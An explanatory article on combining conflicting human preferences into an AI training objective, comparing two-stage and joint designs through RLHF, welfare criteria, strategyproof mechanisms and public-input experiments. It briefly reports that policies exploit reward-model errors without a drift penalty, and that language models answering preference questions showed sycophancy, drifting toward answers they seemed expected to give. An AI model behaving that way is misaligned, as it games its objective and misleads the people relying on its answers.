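# Aggregating conflicting human preferences into an AI training objective: one joint mechanism or two stages

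## What are the two ways to turn many people's preferences into one training objective?

Companies that build chatbots and similar AI systems adjust a model after its initial training to behave more as people want, but people want different things. One user prefers a blunt answer to a medical question and another a cautious one, and political opponents rarely agree on what an even-handed summary looks like. A developer who offers everyone the same model has to combine these conflicting preferences into one training objective, the quantity that training makes the model maximise.

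A training objective can draw on people's preferences over the model's behaviour and on their views about how gains for some should count against losses for others. In a two-stage design, the developer first collects the views and uses them to fix a rule, and only then collects the preferences and trains the model according to that rule. In a joint design, the outcome may depend on both kinds of information together. Nobody seems to have tested the two designs against each other on an AI model, so the comparison has to rest on results about their parts, many of them from economics and voting theory.

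### How comparisons become a policy

People's preferences are usually brought into training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks RLHF into three steps and describes it as now being one component of a longer process, which also includes training on problems with checkable answers.

Developers begin by training the model on good example answers until it can follow instructions. Next they show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgments. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that one. From a large number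 of these choices developers fit a reward model, a learned function whose score for a response predicts how much people will like it. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that the chance of someone preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

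The last step changes the policy, which is the probability that the model gives each possible response. Developers train the policy to favour responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the policy would tend to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Liu and colleagues use "two-stage RLHF" to mean training a reward model and then a policy. The term can be confusing because both of these steps fall within the second stage of a two-stage design, after people have settled the rule for trading off gains and losses.

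Some information is lost in this process. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weak point of pairwise comparisons is that they may hide intensity of preference. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which annotators marked on an eight-point scale how much better one response was, but the developers still reduced each mark to which response was preferred before fitting the reward model. Liu and colleagues also point out that only differences between scores affect the choices in the formula, so adding the same constant to every score has no observable effect.

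Standard training also pools the comparisons of many annotators as if they came from one person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this largely sidesteps the question of how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Pooling still combines them by some rule, but identifying that rule is a separate subject.

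### Utilities and welfare criteria

Reasoning explicitly about how to combine preferences requires a number, called a utility, for how good a policy is for one person or group. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines an annotator's utility in RLHF as the reward function that describes that annotator's own tastes, averaged over the prompts the model will meet and the responses it will give. People's tastes may not be stable enough for this definition. Lambert discusses the reasons, including that preferences drift over time and that the way a screen displays the options affects what people choose. The theory of both designs mostly assumes stable tastes anyway.

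A welfare criterion is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one score for a policy. Economists call it a social welfare function, and Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe the two best-known kinds as candidates for AI systems. The utilitarian kind, called the sum criterion here, scores a policy by the total utility it produces. The Rawlsian kind, called the maximin criterion, scores a policy by the utility of the person who is worst off under it.

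The two ways can differ greatly. In a small example, three equally large groups, A, B and C, will all use the same model, and the developer has three candidate policies.

| Policy | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Total | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 0 |

X wins under the sum criterion, 19 against 15 and 13. Y wins under maximin, since its worst-off group has 5 and the others leave somebody with 1 or 0. Nobody in the example disputes a single number in the table, and they could still argue all day about which model to release. (The example leaves out blends. A model that behaved like X half the time and like Z the other half would give the groups 5, 6 and 5, which is slightly better than Y.)

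Between the two criteria lies a whole range. The power mean of the utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks policies as the sum does when the population is the same. As $p$ falls, low utilities count for more, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity only the lowest one counts, which is maximin. In the example, X stays ahead of Y until $p$ drops to about 0.3. A person can therefore report which criterion they prefer as a single number, including values between the sum and maximin.

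Wojtowicz and colleagues base their use of weighted sums on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences over risky prospects obey the usual axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. A defender of maximin has to reject one of those conditions, usually the requirement that society treat risk as a rational individual would. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so somebody still has to choose them. Korinek and Balwit object to this whole family of criteria because they depend only on consequences for people's utility, while society may also care about duties or rights that no total captures.

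The criteria also need information that comparisons alone do not provide. Adding 5 to each of C's utilities, to get 6, 10 and 14, would not change any of C's comparisons. X would still win under the sum criterion, but it would now win under maximin too, because its worst-off group would have 6. Doubling C's original utilities instead would make Z win under the sum criterion, with 22 against 20 for each of the other two. Under the formula for comparisons, the size of a person's utilities reflects how consistently that person chooses, so an annotator who always chooses consistently looks like one with a lot at stake. The table relies on the assumption that a 5 for A and a 5 for C mean the same thing, and any real design has to justify that assumption.

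### Mechanisms and truthful reports

The table also assumes that the developer knows the utilities. In practice the groups report them, and they can lie. Under the sum criterion, if C claims that Z is worth 16 to it instead of 9, the total for Z rises to 20 and Z beats X. C then gets a true utility of 9 instead of the 1 it would have got by reporting honestly. Groups can also gain by lying under maximin. If A claims that Y is worth 0 to it, the lowest utility under Y appears to be 0, so X wins with a minimum of 1 and A gets 10 instead of 5.

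Economists study this under the name of mechanism design. A mechanism, for present purposes, is a rule that turns people's reports into a policy and, where the designer may use money, into charges. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, repeat the common description of the field as "inverse game theory". A game theorist predicts how people will play a given game, and a mechanism designer picks the game so that people playing for themselves bring about a good result. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if reporting truthfully is a best choice for each participant. It is strategyproof if that holds whatever the other participants report, so that nobody needs to guess what the others are up to. In symbols, write $f$ for the mechanism, $u_i$ for participant $i$'s true utilities, $u_i'$ for any other report and $u_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports. Without charges,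 strategyproofness requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i\big(f(u_i, u_{-i})\big)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[u_i\big(f(u_i', u_{-i})\big)\right]$$

for every participant and every possible set of reports. The expectation is there because a mechanism may use chance.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example without payments. Three evaluators rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two give it a 6. If the developer takes the average, an honest rating from the first evaluator gives 5, but a rating of 0 lowers the result to 4, which is closer to what that evaluator wanted. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 either way. The median is strategyproof here, provided that each evaluator only wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their own.

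When participants can pay money, the classic example is the second-price auction, which the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* works through. Four bidders submit sealed bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, 4. Bidding below your true value can only make you lose an item worth more to you than its price, and bidding above it can only make you win an item at a price above its worth to you. Bidding your true value is therefore the best strategy whatever the others bid. The payment of 4 also equals the loss that the winner's presence imposes on the other bidders, because without the winner the item would have gone to the bidder who valued it at 4. In general, a payment equal to the loss that a person's report imposes on everyone else is called a VCG charge, after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

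Annotators in RLHF label pairs rather than report a utility function, so Kleine Buening and colleagues model lying as labelling the pairs the way someone with different tastes would. Their RLHF algorithm is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they prefer by doing this. How often annotators try is an empirical question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention, strategy, ideology and the platform's hiring methods as things that may shape a label. Someone paid by the task to label prompts may not care much about the final model, but an advocacy group that a developer has invited to help shape it surely does. The designs discussed here are meant for people with that kind of stake.

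### The two-step proposal of 2015

The blog post *mechanism design and voting* (Dean's Dough, 9 October 2015) sets out the choice between the two designs. It discusses elections, auctions and matching systems, such as those that assign pupils to schools, rather than AI. The author observes that designers of such systems usually have a natural or convenient welfare criterion to optimise. In real life, people disagree about the criterion, and societies settle such disagreements by voting.

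The proposal therefore has two steps. In the first, a mechanism elicits people's conceptions of justice or social welfare. In the second, people state their preferences about their own allocation, under a mechanism tuned to the criterion that won the first step. The author believes that people already vote mostly on their idea of the social good and very little on self-interest, which would make the first step more realistic. A footnote adds that many people know this about themselves but don't believe it of their opponents. The post offers no data for either claim.

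The author then gives a reason to expect a single combined mechanism to do better. The designer sometimes has to "buy off" strategic participants to get honest reports. With separate mechanisms, the designer has to make honesty worthwhile within each one. With a combined mechanism, the compensation for honesty in one part can come from the other, sometimes at a lower overall cost. Suppose group A in the example sincerely favours maximin. Admitting this lowers A's utility by five points, since Y would replace X. A designer who can link the two parts might offer A a lower charge in return, or more say on some other question about the model. The post presents this advantage as a general tendency in theory and does not prove it, though a more modest claim, covered later, can be proved.

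The same author doubts that anyone would want to use the best combined mechanism, because it would probably be "weird and complex" and therefore impractical. It might still lead to simpler combined mechanisms, or the two-step approach might prove best in practice because participants can readily understand each step.

A pupil's preference about her own school place is easy to tell apart from her opinion on how fair the system is. The distinction may be harder to draw in AI training, because all of a model's users share one policy. *Aggregation* uses the term "nosy preferences" for preferences about what other people receive, such as not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb. The bomb example could be treated as a preference over the model's behaviour, to be weighed against other people's preferences, or as part of a view about what counts as a good outcome for society. Both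 designs need people to put such concerns in one report or the other, and it isn't obvious that they can.

*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) is probably the closest formal work to the two-step idea. It studies a group choosing among public projects. Stage one uses the participants' forecasts to estimate how much each project would benefit the outside world. In stage two, the participants choose a project through a mechanism with payments that takes those estimates as given. The stage-one reports are predictions that events can later confirm or refute, unlike a welfare criterion. The paper's reason for using two stages still applies, since splitting the problem makes it easier to analyse. Its order of analysis also applies. The paper works out stage two first, because people deciding what to report in stage one will consider how stage two will use their reports.

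### What makes a design joint

A design is joint when there is dependence between the two kinds of report. Whether people answer both questions at the same time is a poor test. A developer could put both questions on one page, compute the criterion from the answers to the first without looking at the answers to the second, and then apply it. That design would in effect still be two-stage.

Write $c$ for all the criteria that people report and $u$ for all the preferences that they report. In a two-stage design some rule $g$ turns the reported criteria into one criterion, and the policy follows from that criterion and the preferences:

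$$W = g(c), \qquad \pi = f(W, u)$$

Reported criteria can affect the policy only through $W$. In a joint design the policy, and the charges if there are any, may be any function of everything:

$$\pi = F(c, u), \qquad t = T(c, u)$$

Suppose that, of the three groups, A and B name the sum criterion and C names maximin, and that stage one picks the criterion by majority vote. The sum wins and the developer trains X. Each group has named the criterion that suits it, since A and B gain from the sum and C gets 5 under maximin but 1 under the sum. Now suppose that A names maximin too, against its own interest. In a two-stage design, A's choice counts as much as C's, because the criterion is chosen before anyone's utilities are considered. Only a joint design could give A's choice more weight on the grounds that A stands to lose by it. That might be a good idea or a terrible one, since groups would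 soon learn to report preferences that made them look disinterested.

Every two-stage design is a special case of a joint design, because $F$ can be the two-stage formula. The best joint design therefore cannot be worse than the best two-stage design when both are judged by the same measure, though this point needs a fuller argument than the one given here. It does not imply that a joint mechanism built in practice will beat a sensible two-stage one.

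### Who sets the criterion, who reports, and who tells the truth

Arguments about the two designs often conflate choices that a developer can make separately, such as who sets the welfare criterion and who reports preferences. The people who set the criterion need not be the people whose preferences count. A company could choose maximin itself and then survey its users about the model's behaviour, or a citizens' assembly could choose the criterion for a company that continues to use paid annotators. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have mostly recruited evaluators through online labour platforms. They suggest drawing on the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies, or letting the people whom a system affects elect those who give feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the annotators represent the population.

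People may misreport either their preferences or the criterion they favour for aggregating them. Even if a mechanism is strategyproof for preferences when the criterion is fixed, people may still gain by misstating the criterion. For example, if Group A sincerely favours maximin and can foresee which policy will follow, it gains five points by naming the sum instead.

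## Who chooses the welfare criterion in today's training methods?

In ordinary RLHF, nobody chooses a welfare criterion. Pooling everyone's comparisons still favours some people's preferences over others', and under idealised conditions it does so according to an eighteenth-century voting rule. An and Du point out more generally that a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, acts as an aggregation rule, often without anyone examining it as one.

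### Pooled comparisons and the Borda score

The voting rule is the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. Here, X, Y and Z from the running example are three responses to one prompt. Groups A and B rank them X, Y, Z, and group C ranks them Z, Y, X. X earns two points each from A and B and none from C, so it scores 4. Y earns one point from every group and scores 3, and Z scores 2. Dividing these scores by six (three groups times two rivals) gives average win rates of 67%, 50% and 33%.

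Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in the same order. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer response $y$ to response $z$, $r_y$ for the score of $y$, and $\sigma$ for the Bradley–Terry formula that turns a gap between scores into a probability. If developers compare every pair equally often, fitting the model means choosing the scores that minimise

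$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \ne z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r_y - r_z)$$

The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to choices that people often make. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score must be zero. For response $y$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_y} = \sum_{z \ne y}\big[\sigma(r_y - r_z) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

and setting it to zero gives

$$\sum_{z \ne y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \ne y} \sigma(r_y - r_z)$$

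The left side is the Borda score, with points counted as shares of annotators. The right side is the fitted model's prediction of that score. Adding ½ to both sides, as if each response had also tied with itself, turns the right side into $f(r_y)$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r_z)$, summed over all responses. Because $f$ is the same for every response and always rises with $t$, one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

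In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.47 for X, 0 for Y and −0.47 for Z. The model then predicts that X beats Y 61% of the time and Z 72% of the time, but the true figure is 67% for both. Both predictions are wrong, but they satisfy the fitting condition, which only requires their average to be right.

The proof doesn't assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but it does idealise the training. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others. Finite best-fitting scores must also exist, which they don't if one response wins every comparison, because raising its score always improves the fit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which states the result for annotators with conflicting preferences, avoids this problem by adding a small penalty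 on large scores.

Real reward models break the second assumption, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, given two responses, a reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank the one every annotator prefers below the other, which no standard voting rule would do. Many developers also replace the annotators' labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The resulting ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats by majority vote. In the example, X beats two rivals, Y beats one and Z beats none, so the order stays the same.

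Borda scores also depend on which responses are in the comparison set. Suppose we add two paraphrases of Y, which every group ranks just below Y. X now earns 4 points each from A and B and none from C, for a total of 8. Y earns 3 from each group, for a total of 9, and wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues take this seriously because language models readily produce many near-copies of the same answer.

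### What comparisons leave out

X also wins under the sum criterion, but partly by luck. If Z really were worth 16 to C, as C claimed earlier, Z would win instead, even though C's ranking and the Borda scores would stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may lose information they need to afford college. The researchers prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from this kind of data, however much of it there is. They also find that the learned order does match the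 order of average utilities if disagreement behaves like random noise with the same distribution for every response.

Maximin's choice also depends on information that the comparisons don't contain. Suppose A valued Y at 0.5 instead of 5. A would still rank the responses X, Y, Z, so every comparison in the dataset would be the same. But the lowest utility under Y would be 0.5, and the lowest under X is 1, so maximin would switch from Y to X.

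These examples assume that people always choose the response they prefer. If people choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the strength of a preference affects how often they choose it, but pooling their choices can still hide that strength. For example, if a third of annotators prefer one response by 3 points and the rest prefer another by 0.98, each response wins half of the pooled comparisons. An indifferent population would produce the same data, but here the first response has the higher total utility.

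Leaving out the intensity of preferences has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. C also can't exaggerate the value of Z if C can only rank it first. But C can still misreport its order, and putting Y first would raise Y's Borda score to 4, level with X.

The data a developer needs depend on the welfare criterion. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The two tie under the sum criterion, but a more egalitarian criterion ranks the first higher. In the models they survey, one comparison per annotator is not enough to determine which response ranks higher under the egalitarian criterion. Two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, if the developer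 records which answers came from the same person.

This is a practical reason to settle the criterion first. A developer who knows that the Borda order is good enough can buy single comparisons from many people, while one who has to use maximin needs to learn more about each person. A developer could also leave the criterion open and collect detailed data from everyone, but this would cost more. A joint design would probably have to do this.

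### Criteria chosen by researchers

Some training methods do name a criterion. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, chose maximin, with groups of annotators in place of individuals. Their method starts with several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, refits each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. Policy training then follows the objective

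$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_g(\pi)\right] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $r_g(\pi)$ is the score that group $g$'s reward model gives to the policy's responses, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In practice, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the policy in that group's favour.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When one group had ten times as many annotators as the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time, below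 the 50% expected by chance. The policies trained on that data beat the original Tulu2-7B in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's, compared with 57.5% and 60% for MaxMin-RLHF.

The same pattern appeared on two other datasets, but each evaluation used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 was both annotator and judge. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, adds that MaxMin-RLHF can be unstable to train and compute-intensive, because it needs several reward models.

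Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of each group's utility scale. Adding 5 points to C's utilities, as in the earlier example, leaves C's comparisons unchanged. Someone has to set the zero points before the lowest score can reliably identify the worst-off group.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a system with an adjustable welfare criterion. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and sorted them into 746 small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft. The system combined these predictions with a power mean and showed the group the draft that scored highest.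 The paper describes the power mean by its inequality aversion $\alpha$, which equals $1 - p$ in the notation used earlier, so $\alpha = 0$ gives the average and $\alpha = \infty$ gives maximin.

They trained the system on a range of values of $\alpha$ but used the average for their main results because it was easier to interpret. Participants preferred its statements to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. Of the questions that initially divided a group, 41% ended with a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

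Changing the criterion did not reliably affect average agreement or the least satisfied member's agreement. The researchers suggest that statements chosen by the average already took minority views into account. The drafts may also have been too alike for the criterion to matter, since the model wrote them all to win the group's agreement. If every candidate is a compromise like Y, the sum and maximin will often pick the same one, so arguing over the criterion would usually matter little. The result may not hold for a chatbot whose possible policies differ as much as X and Z do.

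The design also shows that developers can change a criterion after training. The researchers set $\alpha$ themselves, but they could have let a group choose it before seeing any statements, which would have made the system two-stage.

### Principles chosen by the public

AI developers have gone further in asking the public for principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a set of principles, the constitution, and a model uses them to judge which of two responses is better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that outsiders can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the choices of hired annotators.

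The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They cast 38,252 votes, which works out to about 38 each, though the paper gives an average of 34. After removing duplicates and unsuitable proposals, the researchers had 275 statements.

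The researchers sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus, the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 75% in the other scores 0.675. They set the cut-off at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing constitution contained.

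No statement could pass with less than about 72% estimated support in either group, however popular it was in the other, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is a little unfair in calling the process a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' shares ranks statements in the same order as a power mean of the shares with $p$ close to 0, which lies between the average and maximin. The process therefore applied something like a welfare criterion to the votes, one that the researchers had chosen.

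They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, and the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but rated the one trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly higher for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of American political opinion, across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

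These differences show that the constitution affected the model, though the experiment didn't measure how closely the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. A separate AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

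Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others, and nobody checked the final proposals with the participants. The company reported changes to the document but did not report testing a model before and after them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

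### Rules of conduct and welfare criteria

Neither exercise asked people how to trade off gains for some users against losses for others. Participants mostly gave rules of conduct, such as being objective or easy to understand, or judged particular responses. Someone who wants a chatbot to be objective could favour the sum, maximin or anything in between. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve and didn't weight principles by importance. OpenAI likewise lists as a limitation that participants judged behaviour without weighing principles against each other.

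One statement, that the AI "should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", came close to a welfare criterion. The researchers had included it among the 21 examples of their own that they used to start the American vote. A vote for it shows whose interests the voter thinks should count for more, but not how much more, or whether a developer should choose X or Y when the people who gain from X far outnumber those who lose.

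A welfare criterion may be needed even if people agree on the rules. There was a lot of agreement in these exercises. On the paper's measure of polarisation, the median statement was about as divisive as an 87–13 vote with nobody passing. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may accept a principle and disagree about how to apply it, and the disputes in OpenAI's survey were over particular responses. When two users want different responses to the same prompt, a rule that both accept may not settle which response the model should give.

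In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the public should have a say in training objectives, which a small number of decision-makers usually set. They also want a democratic decision on how much weight each group's preferences receive, perhaps through a council advised by experts. They have not tested this, and they leave open how the council would decide.

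## How can a group's welfare criterion be elicited?

A council choosing a welfare criterion would first need to learn which criterion each member favors. Few people can state theirs as a formula, so someone has to infer it from answers they can give. Most of the research assumes that the criterion is a power mean, which leaves one number, $p$, to find for each person. Combining the members' numbers into a single criterion is a separate, harder problem.

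### What a value of p commits someone to

The power mean given earlier counts everyone equally. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, use a more general version in which each person has a weight $w_i$ and the weights add up to 1:

$$M_p = \left(\sum_{i} w_i\, u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

This expression is undefined at $p = 0$, but as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, $\prod_i u_i^{w_i}$. With equal weights, the geometric mean ranks policies by the product of everyone's utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. Nash welfare is the more egalitarian criterion in Halpern and colleagues' earlier example, where two responses tie under the sum but have geometric means of 2 and 1.73.

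In the running example, X gives the three groups 10, 8 and 1, and Y gives each of them 5.

| $p$ | Criterion | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | average | 6.33 | 5 | X |
| 0.5 | | 5.43 | 5 | X |
| 0.30 | | 5.00 | 5 | about equal |
| 0 | geometric mean (Nash) | 4.31 | 5 | Y |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 2.45 | 5 | Y |
| −∞ | maximin | 1 | 5 | Y |

Y's score never changes because its utilities are all equal, while X's drops as $p$ falls. Z scores lower than Y at every $p$ in the table.

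Pardeshi and colleagues defend the restriction to power means by citing a proof that no other criteria satisfy a set of conditions. One condition is that changing the unit of measurement, say by doubling every utility, must not change the ranking. But moving the zero point can change the ranking. If everyone's utilities rose by 10, X would give 20, 18 and 11, Y would give 15 to each group, and X would stay ahead until $p$ fell to about −1.5. Someone who reports $p = 0$ has therefore chosen Y on the original scale and X on the shifted one. A two-stage design that fixes $p$ in stage one must also fix the scale on which stage two will measure utilities, so that participants know what they are voting for.

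### Inferring p from decisions

People who have already made decisions for others may not need to state a criterion. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of American health officials deciding whether to close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing them helped medically vulnerable people but hurt students and parents. A record of many such decisions, with estimates of how each one affected each person, contains evidence of how the officials weighed some people's welfare against others'.

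A decision-maker can reveal $p$ by giving each option a welfare score or by saying which of two options is better. A single exact score can be enough. Someone who scores X at 5.43 must have $p = 0.5$, because X's power mean equals 5.43 only at that $p$. A comparison gives a range. Preferring X to Y shows that $p$ is above 0.30, and further comparisons narrow the range. When many people are involved, the ranking of two options can reverse more than once as $p$ changes, so one comparison may leave several separate ranges of $p$ possible.

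This difference affects how much data the method needs. If the weights are known and the decision-maker gives scores, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of people affected, $d$. If the decision-maker gives comparisons instead, it grows in proportion to $\log d$, so it doubles between a thousand people and a million. If the weights must also be learned, it grows in proportion to $d \log d$, so it is 2,000 times as large at a million people as at a thousand. Assuming that everyone counts equally therefore greatly reduces the data needed, but it also fixes in advance something that people disagree about.

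If the decision-maker gives the wrong answer with probability $\rho$, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is 4 if a quarter of the answers are wrong and 25 if 40% are. Pardeshi and colleagues also analyse a more realistic kind of noise, similar to the Bradley–Terry formula, in which mistakes are more likely when the two options are nearly equally good.

They tested their algorithm on simulated decision-makers whose $p$ they had chosen themselves, so the tests show that it can recover a criterion but not that any real official has one. The estimates improved with more examples and less noise. They were more variable in the test with comparisons and a negative $p$, possibly because changes in $p$ affect the predicted choices less in that range. If so, errors there may not matter much. The method also takes everyone's utilities as given, which is a more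 serious limitation because stage two of AI training is supposed to determine them.

### Asking questions that narrow p down

A developer who can question people directly doesn't have to rely on their past decisions. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, choose each question based on the previous answers, much as one guesses a number by repeatedly halving the range. They work with losses instead of utilities, which reverses the scale. The average is still $p = 1$, but a larger $p$ is more egalitarian, and at $p = \infty$ only the largest loss counts.

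Suppose a participant must choose between a loss of 1 for only one of two equal groups and a smaller loss $c$ for each group. Someone with $p = 1$ is indifferent when $c$ is 0.5, and someone with $p = 2$ when $c$ is about 0.71. This break-even point approaches 1 as $p$ grows. A sensible first question sets $c$ at 0.75, the midpoint of the possible range. A participant who prefers the loss for both groups has a break-even point above 0.75, and so a $p$ above about 2.4. Ten questions that each halve the range of possible break-even points reduce its width from 0.5 to about 0.0005.

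Becquey and colleagues measure the distance between two criteria by the largest difference between their scores for the same outcome. Halving the range of $p$ itself would waste questions, because going from $p = 1$ to $p = 2$ moves the break-even point by 0.21, while going from 101 to 102 moves it by less than 0.0001.

The researchers tested the method on four language models that have since been superseded (GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout). It needed ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25. But the results depended on where the search began. In a scenario about disaster relief, searches that started at $p = 1$ ended near the average, and searches that started at $p = \infty$ ended at more egalitarian values. They suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

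People may or may not be less suggestible. A developer could check by starting half of the participants at each end and comparing the two halves' distributions of answers. If the distributions differ, the resulting $p$ is partly an effect of the questionnaire.

### What people choose

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, put a version of the question to 2,068 adults in the UK in August 2025. Using a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, they set the value of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked participants how important each higher step was in comparison. The median answer was 83 for the step from 3 to 4, 60 for 7 to 8, and 49 for 9 to 10.

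These answers fit a power mean with $p$ of about 0.52. Layard and Oparina report this as an inequality aversion of 0.48, which is $1 - p$. They fitted one curve to all the answers, so 0.52 isn't any particular respondent's $p$. If a point of utility in the running example meant the same as a point of life satisfaction, the British public would choose X. Among respondents who found the question fairly clear, $p$ was as low as 0.32, which still narrowly favours X.

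The elicited criterion depends on the method. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a study by Cooper and colleagues, who asked 300 UK adults to choose between a certain level of life satisfaction and a gamble between a higher and a lower level. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 according to Layard and Oparina's respondents, but between 2 and 13 judging by the gamble choices, depending on how one combines the answers. For a power mean, the gamble figures imply a $p$ between −2.3 and −0.8, and any value in that range selects Y.

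A developer would therefore release different models depending on which survey it used. Research on income inequality has the same problem. Estimates of inequality aversion are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge transfers from richer to poorer, and between 1 and more than 3 when they compare whole societies. The gambles may also be measuring dislike of risk, which is different from dislike of inequality. I don't know of a way to decide which question reveals what people really think, and they may not have a settled view.

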